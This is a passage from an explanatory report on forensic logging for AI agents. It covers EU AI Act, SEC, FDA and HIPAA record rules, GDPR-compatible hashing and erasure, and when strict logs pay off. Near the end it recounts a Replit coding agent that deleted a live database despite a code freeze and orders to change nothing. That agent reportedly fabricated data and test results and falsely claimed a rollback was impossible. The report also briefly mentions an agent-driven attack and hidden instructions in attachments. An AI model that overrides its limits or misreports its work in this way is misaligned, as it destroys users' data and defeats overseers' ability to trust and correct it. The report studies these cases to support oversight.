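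General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Under the draft guidelines, if a vendor presents an agent as suitable for a broad range of work and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the agent's intended purpose includes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the vendor's advertisements show the agent shortlisting job candidates. On this reading, the manufacturer's invoice agent could be high-risk because of how its vendor markets it, even if the manufacturer uses it only for invoices.

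Dividing a high-risk task among several agents may not avoid the rules either. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines also cover agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. The manufacturer could also take on the provider's duties if it started choosing employees with an agent that was not previously high-risk. The guidelines will not be binding even in their final form, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

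### The new dates

The logging duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The regulation left the wording of the three logging provisions unchanged.

| Type of system | Logging duties apply from |
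|---|---|
| High-risk through Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk through product safety | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime and obliged the Commission to add matching requirements, including those on logs, to the EU's machinery rules by August 2028.

The Act also exempts a system that a provider lawfully puts on the market before its compliance date, until its design changes significantly. Selling one unit before that date exempts later units of the same type. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

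The regulation's explanation of the exemption leaves unclear whether replacing an agent's model counts as a significant design change. Vendors replace these models every few months, so few agents would stay exempt for long if it does. Otherwise, a vendor could sell a hiring agent in November 2027 and continue supplying it for years without the logs that a competitor's agent must keep.

### Reporting serious incidents

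Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. It also has a final deadline, which runs from the day it learns of the incident:

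- 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents

A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. This will often be necessary with agents. Hugging Face published its first account of the July attack without knowing which model had carried it out.

The provider then has to investigate, but until it informs the authorities, the investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Suppose a hiring agent has been rejecting applicants because of their age. The provider must tell the authorities before it retrains the live model to see whether the problem disappears. Testing a copy first should be acceptable, because that leaves the original unchanged.

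This part of the Act comes closest to requiring that evidence be preserved, but it has gaps. The provider must inform the authorities but need not wait for their permission. The provision refers to investigations that alter the system, so it's unclear whether it would stop a routine update that replaced the model the day after the incident. The logs have no special protection beyond the six-month minimum retention period.

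The postponement covers only part of the Act, and *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives 2 August 2026 as the date the reporting duty came into force. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice that accompanied draft guidance and a reporting template, gave the same month. But the provision that determines which systems are high-risk is among those postponed, so until December 2027 the duty is formally in force but probably applies to few or no systems.

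Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. This duty has applied since August 2025 and is more relevant to an event like the attack on Hugging Face. It may not clearly cover that attack either, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

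The 2026 regulation also lets the AI Office order a company to retain all the data and documents that the office considers necessary to assess compliance. Its inspectors can copy records and seal premises. These powers cover AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, with some exceptions, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. If OpenAI sold an agent that ran on its own model, the office could order it to keep the transcripts. A retention order can only preserve records that still exist, so it would not have recovered the times missing from the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied.

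### ISO/IEC 24970 and its European counterpart

Article 12 is short because EU product law usually leaves the details to technical standards. If a provider follows a "harmonised" standard, one that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers.

Two standards on logging are in preparation. The international one is ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. The European one, prEN 18229-1, refers to it and connects it to the Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, the last stage before publication, and that prEN 18229-1 was out for comment. According to *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), a regularly updated briefing, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared by 21 October, and it concerns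 quality management. So no logging standard yet gives a provider the presumption of compliance. The standards bodies had already missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, describes an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970. That draft calls for log entries during normal operation, when automatic monitoring detects something, and when a person intervenes. For errors, the log should contain the operation that failed, any retries and fallbacks, and whether the system escalated the problem to someone. The log should also contain timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identities.

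An agent's log in this form would fill some gaps in an ordinary audit trail, because it would show blocked attempts and retries. But the draft leaves the format open, and each organisation's governance rules determine who may read, write or delete the logs. VDE's summary mentions secure storage and backups but no hash chain or outside witness. The manufacturer could follow such a standard carefully and still be the only party able to vouch for its log.

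### Rules that apply whoever acts

Three older American rules cover records in particular industries. They make no exception for records that software creates, so they still apply when a company gives the work to an agent.

**SEC Rule 17a-4** applies to brokers and dealers in securities. It requires them to preserve specified records, such as ledgers, customer orders and business communications, mostly for three or six years. For electronic records, it offers a choice between two methods:

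1. The firm stores the record in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase during the retention period.
2. The firm keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, with enough information to recreate the original record.

The SEC, the US securities regulator, added the second method in 2022. Before that, firms storing records electronically had to use write-once storage.

Suppose a broker's agent records a customer's order for 500 shares at 10:41 and changes it to 50 at 10:43. Write-once storage keeps the first entry and adds the correction as a new one. Under the audit-trail method, the system can overwrite the order, but the trail must show what changed and when, and an examiner must be able to recreate the order for 500. The trail must also identify the individual who made the change "if applicable", which leaves room for changes made by software but doesn't clearly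 require the firm to identify the agent or the model.

The firm must also have a senior executive or an outside company undertake to give regulators the records. This reduces the firm's control over access but doesn't show that the records are true.

Rule 17a-4 comes close to a forensic standard for storage, but it covers only the records it lists. If the agent emails a client about the order, the email probably counts as a business communication. The rule doesn't clearly cover the model's input or the reasoning that led it to change 500 to 50. An examiner might be able to prove that the agent changed the order but not find out why.

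The rule also requires automatic checks that the storage process is complete and accurate, but these can't catch a false order that the harness sent to storage.

**21 CFR Part 11** applies to companies that keep electronic records under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, including makers of drugs and medical devices. These companies must use secure, computer-generated audit trails that independently record when someone creates, changes or deletes a record. A change may not obscure the earlier entry, so if an agent in a drug factory corrects a storage temperature from 8 °C to 5 °C, the 8 °C must remain visible.

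The company must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record it concerns. For a drug batch's production records, that is generally until a year after the batch's expiry date, which can mean several years.

Part 11 sets unusually strong requirements for approvals. An electronic signature must belong to one individual, and an agent can't sign in that person's place. The signed record must show the person's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as "review" or "approval". The company must also link the signature to the record so that nobody can move the signature to another record by ordinary means. Under these rules, the manufacturer in the payment case could not have had an approval that lacked a time or might refer to a different supplier, which were two of the gaps that made its own policy undecidable. However, Part 11 doesn't require a copy of what the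 person saw on the screen.

The FDA wrote Part 11 in 1997 with people at keyboards in mind. It requires the audit trail to cover "operator entries and actions" but doesn't specify whether an agent counts as an operator. The safest reading is that it does, since otherwise a company could avoid the trail by automating the work. The FDA also relaxed enforcement in its 2003 guidance, which said it would use discretion in enforcing Part 11's own audit-trail requirement while continuing to enforce the underlying rules on drug and device records.

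**The HIPAA Security Rule** covers US health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle patient data for them. Its audit-control standard requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic health information. The rule does not list the fields to record. A separate provision requires organisations to review their activity records regularly.

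HIPAA also requires a unique name or number for each user. If a hospital let an agent work through a nurse's account, every record the agent opened would be wrongly logged under the nurse's name.

The rule sets no explicit retention period for these logs. Organisations must keep required documentation for six years, but lawyers disagree about whether this includes raw logs. Another standard protects health information from improper alteration, but it applies to patient data and not specifically to the log. A hospital could therefore satisfy the audit-control standard with an ordinary audit trail.

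### AIUC-1 and the IETF draft

Customers and insurers can ask for more than the law does. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company developed AIUC-1, a voluntary standard for companies that sell AI agents. Brian Kuan, who wrote an open-source logging tool for agents, says in Help Net Security's *Halo-record* that AIUC-1 now requires tamper-evident logging while an agent runs, and that insurers are starting to ask about such logging too.

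If so, AIUC-1 goes further than the EU AI Act on this point. Kuan has a financial interest, though, because he plans to fund his work by selling a witness service. "Tamper-evident" could also mean just a hash chain, so a customer who relies on an AIUC-1 certificate should ask who holds the latest hash.

The IETF has not adopted the Agent Audit Trail draft, and anyone can submit a draft to the IETF. The document contains capitalised instructions such as "MUST" and is labelled as intended for the standards track, but that label reflects only its author's intention. Under the notice on its cover page, it should be cited only as "work in progress". The first version, from March 2026, had an expiry date of 29 September.

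Sharif maps the draft's fields to the EU AI Act and several security standards, but no regulator has endorsed the mapping, and parts of it are wrong or out of date. The draft gives August 2026 as the start of the logging duty. It also says Article 12(2) requires logs to conform to recognised standards or common specifications, but the adopted Article 12 contains no such requirement. A company can still use the format, whose hash chain goes beyond what the Act requires, but using it doesn't prove compliance.

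### Where the law approaches a forensic standard

The strictest legal requirements concern what happens to a record after someone has stored it, not whether it was true to begin with.

| Rule | Who must keep what | Minimum period | Protection against changes | Help with reconstruction | Standard reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI: event logs | Usually six months | None specified | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Audit trail |
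| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI: incident reports, no separate log | None | Limits on altering the system before informing authorities | Helps preserve the system for study | Partly forensic, after an incident |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Brokers and dealers: specified business records | Mostly three or six years | Write-once storage or a complete trail of changes | Original record must be recoverable | Close to forensic for stored records |
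| 21 CFR Part 11 | Companies under FDA record rules: history of each electronic record | As long as the record itself | Secure trail that preserves earlier entries | Earlier values, and who signed and why | Close to forensic for changes and approvals |
| HIPAA audit controls | Health organisations and their contractors: system activity | None stated for logs | None specified for logs | No required fields | Audit trail |
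| AIUC-1 (voluntary) | Companies that choose certification: logs of running agents | Depends on the standard's terms | Tamper evidence, according to Kuan | Depends on the standard's terms | Possibly close to forensic |
| IETF draft (not adopted) | Nobody is bound by it | None with legal force | Hash chain, optional signatures | Mostly hashes, so someone must keep the originals | Tamper-evident audit trail |

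## How can detailed logs be kept without exposing people and secrets?

Most record-keeping laws set a minimum retention period, but data-protection law limits what a company may keep and for how long. To reconstruct the change of bank details, an investigator needs everything the model received on 3 March. Besides the supplier's email, that could include an employee's sick note from the same mailbox, a password in a settings file and another supplier's confidential prices. A company that keeps all this for years has to protect it, and a tamper-evident log makes it hard to delete any of it.

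No method removes the conflict between keeping detailed logs and protecting people and secrets. The most workable compromise is probably to keep the content in a protected store, where the operator can delete it, and to put only cryptographic fingerprints of it in the tamper-evident log.

### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person, including a work email with someone's name on it. Three of its rules matter most for logs:

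- **Data minimisation:** an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose.
- **Storage limitation:** it must delete the data or make them anonymous once it no longer needs them for that purpose.
- **Right to erasure:** people can require it to delete their data in certain circumstances, for instance when it no longer needs them.

An organisation can refuse erasure if it needs the data to meet a legal duty under EU or national law, or to bring or defend a legal claim. If the supplier's bookkeeper asked the manufacturer to erase the email of 3 March, the manufacturer could probably refuse while the dispute lasted. Both exceptions cover only data the organisation needs, so they wouldn't justify keeping every email the agent has ever read in case somebody sues.

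The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addresses a similar problem in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The guidelines apply only in part to a chain that one organisation controls, but the board says their safeguards could still be useful there. Under the guidelines, organisations must erase personal data once it has served its purpose and any legal retention period has ended. EU anti-money-laundering rules, for example, require some companies to keep identity and transaction data for at least five years after a business relationship ends.

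The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) rejects technical impossibility as an excuse, so a company can't refuse an erasure request because its log is append-only. Correcting an error is easier, because a later entry can sometimes cancel the earlier one.

### Redaction before storage

Software can remove sensitive details from a log entry before storing it. This works well for passwords, because an investigator usually needs to know which account the agent used, not the password itself. But the software may miss a password that someone wrote in an ordinary sentence, or remove the supplier's new account number, which is the central fact in the dispute.

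Excessive redaction can badly damage evidence, as a copyright case that news publishers brought against OpenAI shows. OpenAI had to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations. According to The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026), the company used an AI tool to make over 19 billion redactions, or roughly a thousand per conversation. The judge called the result "frankly mindboggling" and told OpenAI to redo the work with less redaction (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*).

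OpenAI could produce a new version a week later because it had stored the conversations unredacted and redacted them only before handing them over. A company that redacts before storage has no original from which to make a new version.

Redaction can also make it harder to compare two records of the same events. If an independent recorder replaces an account number with a label and the harness doesn't, the records will differ even though neither was falsified. The operator should either use the same redaction rules for both or compare the records before redacting them.

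### Why a plain hash doesn't hide a short number

Software can replace a sensitive number with its hash instead of deleting it, but the number is easy to guess when there are few possible values.

Suppose a log contains y = H(x), where x is a nine-digit identifier such as a US Social Security number. There are 10⁹ possible values, from 000000000 to 999999999. An attacker hashes each in turn until the result equals y. At ten million attempts per second, this takes at most

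10⁹ / 10⁷ = 100 seconds,

and about 50 seconds on average. Staff at the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, wrote in 2024 that current computers can reverse a hashed Social Security number in seconds.

Extra information makes it even faster to guess what was hashed. Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority and EDPS release guidance on hashing* gives the example of an attacker who knows that the hashes came from one operator's phone numbers. Someone with a list of email addresses can hash each one and look for matches. The FTC alleged that the counselling service BetterHelp sent Facebook the hashed email addresses of people seeking therapy, knowing that Facebook would identify them.

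The usual remedy is to add something the attacker can't guess. A salt, s, is a random value that the software joins to the input before hashing, which gives H(s ‖ x). A keyed hash uses a secret key, k, in a similar way. The table assumes that s and k are each 256 bits long.

| What the log contains | Attacker has only the log | Attacker also has the salt or key |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hash | At most 10⁹ attempts | Not applicable |
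| Hash with a new salt for each entry | Infeasible, with about 10⁷⁷ possible salts | At most 10⁹ attempts per entry |
| Keyed hash with one key for the whole log | Infeasible, with about 10⁷⁷ possible keys | 10⁹ attempts are enough to reverse every entry |

The salt or key must therefore be stored away from the log. Websites often store salts beside their users' password hashes. The salts stop an attacker from preparing one table of guesses to use against every user, but salts stored this way wouldn't protect a nine-digit number.

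The choice between a salt and a key also affects whether a reader can link entries. With one key, the same account number always produces the same hash, so an investigator can tell that two payments went to the same account without knowing which one. A thief could use the same repeated hashes to track a person's activity across the log. Using a new salt for each entry prevents both the investigator and the thief from linking entries this way.

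Long random access tokens don't need this protection, because there are too many possibilities to guess. OpenAI and Hugging Face could in principle have compared plain hashes of such tokens to discover that they were investigating the same attack, without showing each other the tokens.

The EDPB considers a hash of personal data to be personal data, even if it is salted or keyed, so the GDPR still applies. But other guidelines, still in draft, say the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Under that approach, the log's latest hash might be anonymous for an outside witness that has no other information and no realistic way to get it.

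### Deleting content without breaking the chain

If the manufacturer erases the email in r₁ from an ordinary hash chain, nobody can recompute h₁ to check the link. The solution is to chain a salted fingerprint of the record instead of the record itself:

cᵢ = H(sᵢ ‖ rᵢ)

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ cᵢ)

The tamper-evident log contains only cᵢ and hᵢ, while the record and its salt are stored separately. When the manufacturer erases r₁ and s₁, c₁ remains and every link still passes verification. With a separate fingerprint for each field, the manufacturer could erase the email's text but keep the account numbers. The EDPB similarly recommends that anyone who has to put personal data on a blockchain store only a proof there and keep the data elsewhere.

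Encryption offers another way to delete:

1. The software creates a random key for each person.
2. It encrypts that person's data with the key and adds the encrypted text to the hash chain.
3. It stores the key in a separate system.
4. When the person's data must go, the operator destroys every copy of the key.

Destroying a record's encryption key leaves the encrypted text in place, so the chain remains intact. This is especially useful for backups and write-once storage, where the operator can't remove individual records. But the EDPB warns that destroying the key doesn't help if someone has already copied it, and that even good encryption may eventually be broken.

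It's also often unclear whose key to use. The email of 3 March might name the supplier's bookkeeper, its owner and an employee of the manufacturer. If the software encrypts the email with only the bookkeeper's key, destroying that key to erase the bookkeeper's data makes the email unreadable for everyone. If it encrypts a separate copy with each person's key, destroying one key leaves the bookkeeper's data readable in the other copies.

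Both methods also make it easier for a dishonest operator to destroy evidence and claim that it was done for privacy. The log would show that the email was missing, but not whether it was erased lawfully or to hide evidence. The operator should therefore log who requested each deletion, when and on what grounds. An outside witness can help establish when that entry was made, but not whether the request was genuine.

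### What does an investigator lose when only fingerprints survive?

An investigator can use a fingerprint to confirm evidence that someone else has kept, but not to discover anything new. In the table's example, the log of the disputed payment stores times and operations in plain text, and the email and account number as separate salted fingerprints.

| Question | Content survives | Fingerprints and salts survive | Only fingerprints survive |
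|---|---|---|---|
| Did the log record a change of bank details at 10:41? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What new account number did the agent enter? | The investigator can read it | The investigator can test possible numbers | Unknown |
| Did the model receive the email that the supplier's mail server holds? | The investigator can compare the texts | Yes, if the fingerprints match | Unknown |
| Did an attachment contain hidden instructions? | The investigator can search it | Only if another copy exists and matches | Unknown |

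In the middle column, the investigator can recover the account number by guessing, as an attacker would, but an email is too long and varied to guess.

A failed match is weak evidence, because the mail server's copy also wouldn't match if the harness had merely shortened the email before sending it to the model.

After the salts are deleted, the remaining fingerprints mainly keep the rest of the chain verifiable. The EDPB says a blockchain entry in this state has "lost all its semantics". Before deleting anything, the manufacturer should therefore decide which content it may need in a dispute.

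### Two approvals and short retention

Split access prevents any one person from reading the protected store. Suppose K is the key that decrypts it. The operator generates a random string, A, of the same length and computes

B = K ⊕ A,

where ⊕ combines the two strings bit by bit. Someone with both A and B can recover K by computing A ⊕ B, but either part alone reveals nothing about it. The manufacturer's privacy officer could hold A and an outside law firm B, so that nobody could open the store unless both agreed.

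This arrangement has a serious weakness in a dispute, because the manufacturer could refuse to provide its part or claim to have lost it. Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme can instead split a key into three parts, any two of which can recover it. If two outsiders held the second and third parts, they could open the store without the manufacturer. Requiring two approvals still gives little protection if the second person always agrees, or if the first reader keeps a copy of the decrypted logs.

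Short retention reduces the amount of data at risk. The operator might delete full content after 30 days by default, but automatically keep it longer after a complaint, a blocked action or a payment made within a day of a change of bank details. The last rule would have preserved the run of 3 March before anyone complained. However, someone has to foresee the warning signs. If a fraud triggered no alert and was discovered after two months, only fingerprints of the deleted content would remain.

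### When a court overrides deletion

A court can order a company to keep data it has promised to delete. OpenAI let ChatGPT users delete their conversations, but the publishers suing it wanted those conversations as evidence. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve all its output logs and instead asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the ones that users wanted deleted.

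On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Judge Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to preserve and separate all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it. OpenAI had not said by then whether it would do so without a court order. A more senior judge, Sidney Stein, kept the order in force in June, according to Law360's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders* (2025).

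OpenAI's broad duty to preserve chats ended for conversations from 26 September onward, after it reached an agreement with the news outlets. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI still had to keep what it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving the output of certain accounts.

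The exemption for European users avoided a difficult legal question. The GDPR's exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or national law, so an American court order doesn't qualify by itself. The exception for legal claims isn't expressly limited to European courts, but it would be hard to argue that a copyright case required keeping every user's deleted conversations.

The publishers also obtained some of the logs. In January 2026, Stein upheld an order to hand over the 20 million conversations. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, lists the three safeguards Stein considered sufficient: reducing the logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and restricting use of the material under a protective order. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI calls the demand an invasion of users' privacy and says it has limited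 the publishers' ability to copy and print irrelevant data.

In July 2026, The New York Times and other publishers alleged that OpenAI had continued deleting logs despite the preservation order and had replaced about 5% of the 20 million conversations because the originals were gone. OpenAI told the court in August that it had not violated the order, according to Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*.

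A legal hold on an agent's logs has to cover keys and salts as well as files, because the preserved files become unreadable if an automatic job goes on destroying keys. A searchable log makes a narrower hold possible. If the manufacturer can find every entry about one supplier, it can offer to preserve those and continue deleting the rest. OpenAI had told the court in January 2025 that it couldn't preserve only the conversations that mentioned the publishers' work, a claim the publishers now say was false.

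### Logs as a target for theft

An agent's transcript combines material that a company normally keeps in separate systems. An intruder who steals the manufacturer's transcripts might get emails, bank details and passwords without breaking into the mail server or the supplier database. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz found that the AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys.

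The methods above include some protections, such as removing passwords before storage and keeping decryption keys on another system. The EDPB also recommends controlling and recording access, and planning for a breach. An operator could add an alarm for anyone who opens an unusually large number of transcripts. People who can read the logs should not be able to alter the record of who read them, since otherwise a thief with an employee's password could delete the evidence of their access.

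Outside investigators can examine the logs on a computer that the operator or a neutral party controls and take away only the relevant entries, so they may not need full copies. But the operator must not be able to use this arrangement to obstruct them. The New York Times complains that OpenAI's restricted environment for inspecting training data suffered nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week.

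### Logs as workplace surveillance

A log of an agent's conduct also records the questions and mistakes of the people who work with it, and when they worked. To prove that an employee gave informed approval, the manufacturer might record what was on the screen and how long the employee looked at it. A manager could use the same data to rank employees by speed, which might encourage employees to approve changes without reading them.

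The GDPR requires a company to specify why it collects personal data and not to reuse the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. The manufacturer could state in writing that it will open detailed logs only to investigate an incident, and require that one of the two people who approve access be an employee representative. Managers could receive totals for a whole team instead of individual transcripts. In Germany, works councils, which represent employees, have a legal say before an employer introduces technology to monitor workers' behaviour or performance.

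Employees also need to know about the monitoring beforehand. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's private messages on a work account and then dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect the engineer's privacy, partly because its courts had not established whether the employer had warned him about the nature and extent of the monitoring.

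Using AI to analyse the logs can create further obligations. Annex III of the EU AI Act, which lists high-risk systems, includes those that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. An AI system that graded employees from the invoice agent's logs would therefore probably be high-risk and need its own logs once the Act's logging duties apply.

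## Which agent actions justify forensic logging?

A detailed log can leak other people's data or be used to watch employees, so an operator needs a good reason to keep one. Much of what agents do doesn't justify these risks. Infosecurity Magazine argues that an agent that summarises public documents doesn't need the same controls as one that moves money, changes records, messages outsiders or works on production systems, the live systems a business depends on.

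Operators also have more than two options. Since tamper detection costs far less than a second recorder and years of stored content, it makes sense to distinguish three levels:

- **Audit trail.** The operator records the account, time, operation and result.
- **Tamper-evident trail.** The operator also records the exact change, puts the entries in a hash chain and regularly sends the latest hash to an outside witness.
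- **Full forensic log.** The operator adds the model's full input, blocked attempts, approvals with a copy of what the approver saw, and replies from external systems. An independent recorder keeps a second account.

### Six criteria

A forensic log is useful only if someone later has to establish what happened, ordinary records leave room for doubt, and resolving that doubt matters. Six properties of an action affect whether these conditions will hold.

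| Criterion | Why it matters | In the disputed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | More depends on getting the answer right | $48,000 |
| Irreversibility | If the operator can cheaply undo the action, few people will pay to find out what caused it | The money has probably gone |
| Effect on third parties | Outsiders can't inspect the operator's systems and have little reason to trust its account | The supplier is still unpaid |
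| Likelihood of dispute | Someone has to want the facts settled | High, since each company can blame the other |
| Delay before discovery | Ordinary logs may expire first | Three weeks |
| Control of the ordinary record | If the agent or operator could alter the record, outsiders can't rely on it | The manufacturer holds both the transcript and the supplier database |

An action's severity isn't enough to justify forensic logging. A $5 million transfer to a supplier that the manufacturer has paid for years involves far more than $48,000, but the bank has its own record, and the supplier will notice within days if the money doesn't arrive. Changing a payee moves no money, but it can divert every later payment, and the only record of the change may be in a database that the manufacturer controls.

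The choice between the two higher levels depends mainly on who controls the record. If someone outside the operator's control already has a good record of what happened, a witnessed hash chain is often enough. Otherwise, the operator needs a second account of the events.

### Two deletions by coding agents

Whether an action can be undone is easy to misjudge at the time. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, whose software builds programs from plain-language requests, deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page reports that the agent did this during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The agent also reportedly fabricated data and test results.

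The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent had said it had destroyed every version of the database, but that the rollback worked. Because an agent can be wrong about whether data is recoverable, an operator should test its backups beforehand to learn how reversible a deletion would be.

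According to a description quoted in The Stack, the rollback feature reverts both database changes and "AI conversation context." Restoring the data could therefore remove the conversation that would help investigators explain the deletion. Lemkin had shared screenshots of the agent's replies, but screenshots capture only what a user thinks to save, so a log has to be stored outside the environment that a rollback restores.

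Nobody seriously disputed that the deletion happened. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged it two days after Lemkin's posts and called it unacceptable. According to Fortune (2025), Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases, improving rollbacks and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. These measures probably protect future customers better than any log would, because an agent can't delete a production database it can't reach. They also reduce how much logging a deletion needs, since a customer with a working backup has less to lose.

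It is harder to establish who had allowed the agent to do it. In *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, Solozobov (2026) discusses the Replit case and a February 2026 "Terraform-destroy event" involving Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code at DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. Terraform is a tool for managing cloud infrastructure, and its destroy command can remove a whole set of servers and databases at once. Solozobov writes that the destructive act is documented in both cases, but no single record establishes under what authority it took place.

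Solozobov criticizes the habit of assuming that evidence is sufficient because a record exists, and calls it the "container fallacy". Suppose a tool gateway logs that it permitted a command, and the command destroys a database. The gateway received only the request, so its log doesn't show what the command did to the database, though a reader may assume it does.

Solozobov proposes taking one question at a time and checking whether the surviving records contain each property needed to answer it, such as who acted, on whose authority, under which policy and on what data. The accompanying software gave completeness scores from 53.6% to 100% on 140 synthetic scenarios and three public incidents. Solozobov presents these results as evidence that the method can run, not as validation.

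For deletions, the most valuable parts of a forensic log may be the permissions and approvals, because people can see that a database is gone without knowing which instructions and access led to its loss.

### A level for each kind of action

The table applies the six criteria to common agent actions.

| Action | Level | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to an established payee | Tamper-evident trail | The bank has its own record, and the payee will complain if the money doesn't arrive |
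| Change of payee | Full forensic log | It can divert every later payment, fraud may take weeks to surface, and the operator often has the only record |
| Deletion of production data | Full forensic log | The operator may be unable to undo it, and ordinary records may disappear with the data |
| Change to permissions or credentials | Full forensic log | It may let the agent do anything else in this table, or edit its own records |
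| Code merge or deployment | Tamper-evident trail; full log if the software handles money or safety | The repository stores the exact change, and developers usually have copies |
| Clinical order, such as a prescription | Full forensic log | An error can kill, and a claim may follow years later |
| Control of physical equipment | Full forensic log if it could injure someone; otherwise audit trail | Nobody can undo an injury, but few people will dispute the setting of an office thermostat |
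| Message to an outsider | Tamper-evident trail; full log if it makes an offer or promise | The recipient has a copy, but not the reason the agent sent it |
| Access to sensitive data | Tamper-evident trail | Reading changes nothing, so the log may be the only trace, but a full log would create another copy of the data |
| Public web read | Audit trail | Agents make a great many, and an ordinary one harms nobody |

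These judgements are for typical cases, and the details of a case can change them. Legal status can't replace the criteria, because the EU's high-risk category leaves out most payment agents. Industry rules may also require more than the table does.

Access to sensitive data is the most difficult action to log. If a hospital's agent opens the wrong patient's file, the hospital needs proof of which file it opened and when. Storing the file's contents in the log would expose the patient a second time. Because the hospital already keeps the file, the log can instead hold the file's identifier, its version and a salted hash of its contents.

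### A cost test for borderline cases

A simple formula can help where the criteria point in different directions. It is a rule of thumb proposed here, not an established standard.

Let p be the chance that an action leads to an investigation, and L the loss that someone avoids if the investigation settles the facts. Suppose the ordinary record would settle them with probability q₀ and the stricter log with probability q₁. The gain is r = q₁ − q₀. The ordinary record avoids an expected loss of p × q₀ × L, and the stricter log p × q₁ × L. The difference is p × r × L, so the stricter log is worth using when its extra cost per action, c, satisfies

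c < p × r × L

Suppose one payment in 10,000 leads to an investigation, the stricter log raises the chance of settling the facts from 40% to 90%, and settling them avoids a loss of $50,000. The limit is then

1/10,000 × 0.5 × $50,000 = $2.50 per payment.

The other figures in this table are also invented, to show how the limit varies.

| Action | p | r | L | Limit per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
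| Payment | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | $50,000 | $2.50 |
| Payment, with good bank records | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | $50,000 | $0.50 |
| Change of payee | 1 in 1,000 | 0.6 | $50,000 | $30 |
| Clinical order | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | $5 million | $25 |
| Public web read | 1 in 10 million | 0.2 | $50,000 | $0.001 |

A stricter log adds little when an independent party can already answer most of the questions, so the bank's records reduce the limit by four fifths. Clinical orders easily pass the test, even though they are rarely investigated.

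Much of the cost of strict logging is fixed, so the cost per payment also depends on volume. If an independent recorder, an outside witness and the staff to maintain them cost $20,000 a year, a company that makes 10,000 payments a year pays $2 for each, which is under the $2.50 limit. At 5,000 payments, the cost rises to $4 each, and the company should look for a cheaper option. The break-even point is 8,000 payments a year.

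The test has several weaknesses. Few companies know p, and a small company may never have had an investigation. The cost should include the risk that someone steals the log, which is also hard to estimate. The formula treats actions separately, although an investigator usually needs the records of a whole run.

The largest problem is deciding whose loss counts as L. If the manufacturer's agent caused the false payment, a log that proves it may increase the manufacturer's losses, in which case the test would not justify keeping one. The supplier or an insurer might reach the opposite answer with the same figures. A fair calculation counts everyone's losses, but operators have little reason to make one unless a contract, an insurer or the law requires it.

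### How much does storage cost?

Storage is a small part of the bill, at least for agents that mostly handle text. Take a company with these characteristics:

- Its agents make 1,000 runs a day, with 50 model calls in each.
- The first call sends 40 KB of instructions and tool descriptions.
- Each call adds 8 KB to the conversation, and the harness sends the whole conversation again with the next call.
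- The company keeps everything for seven years.
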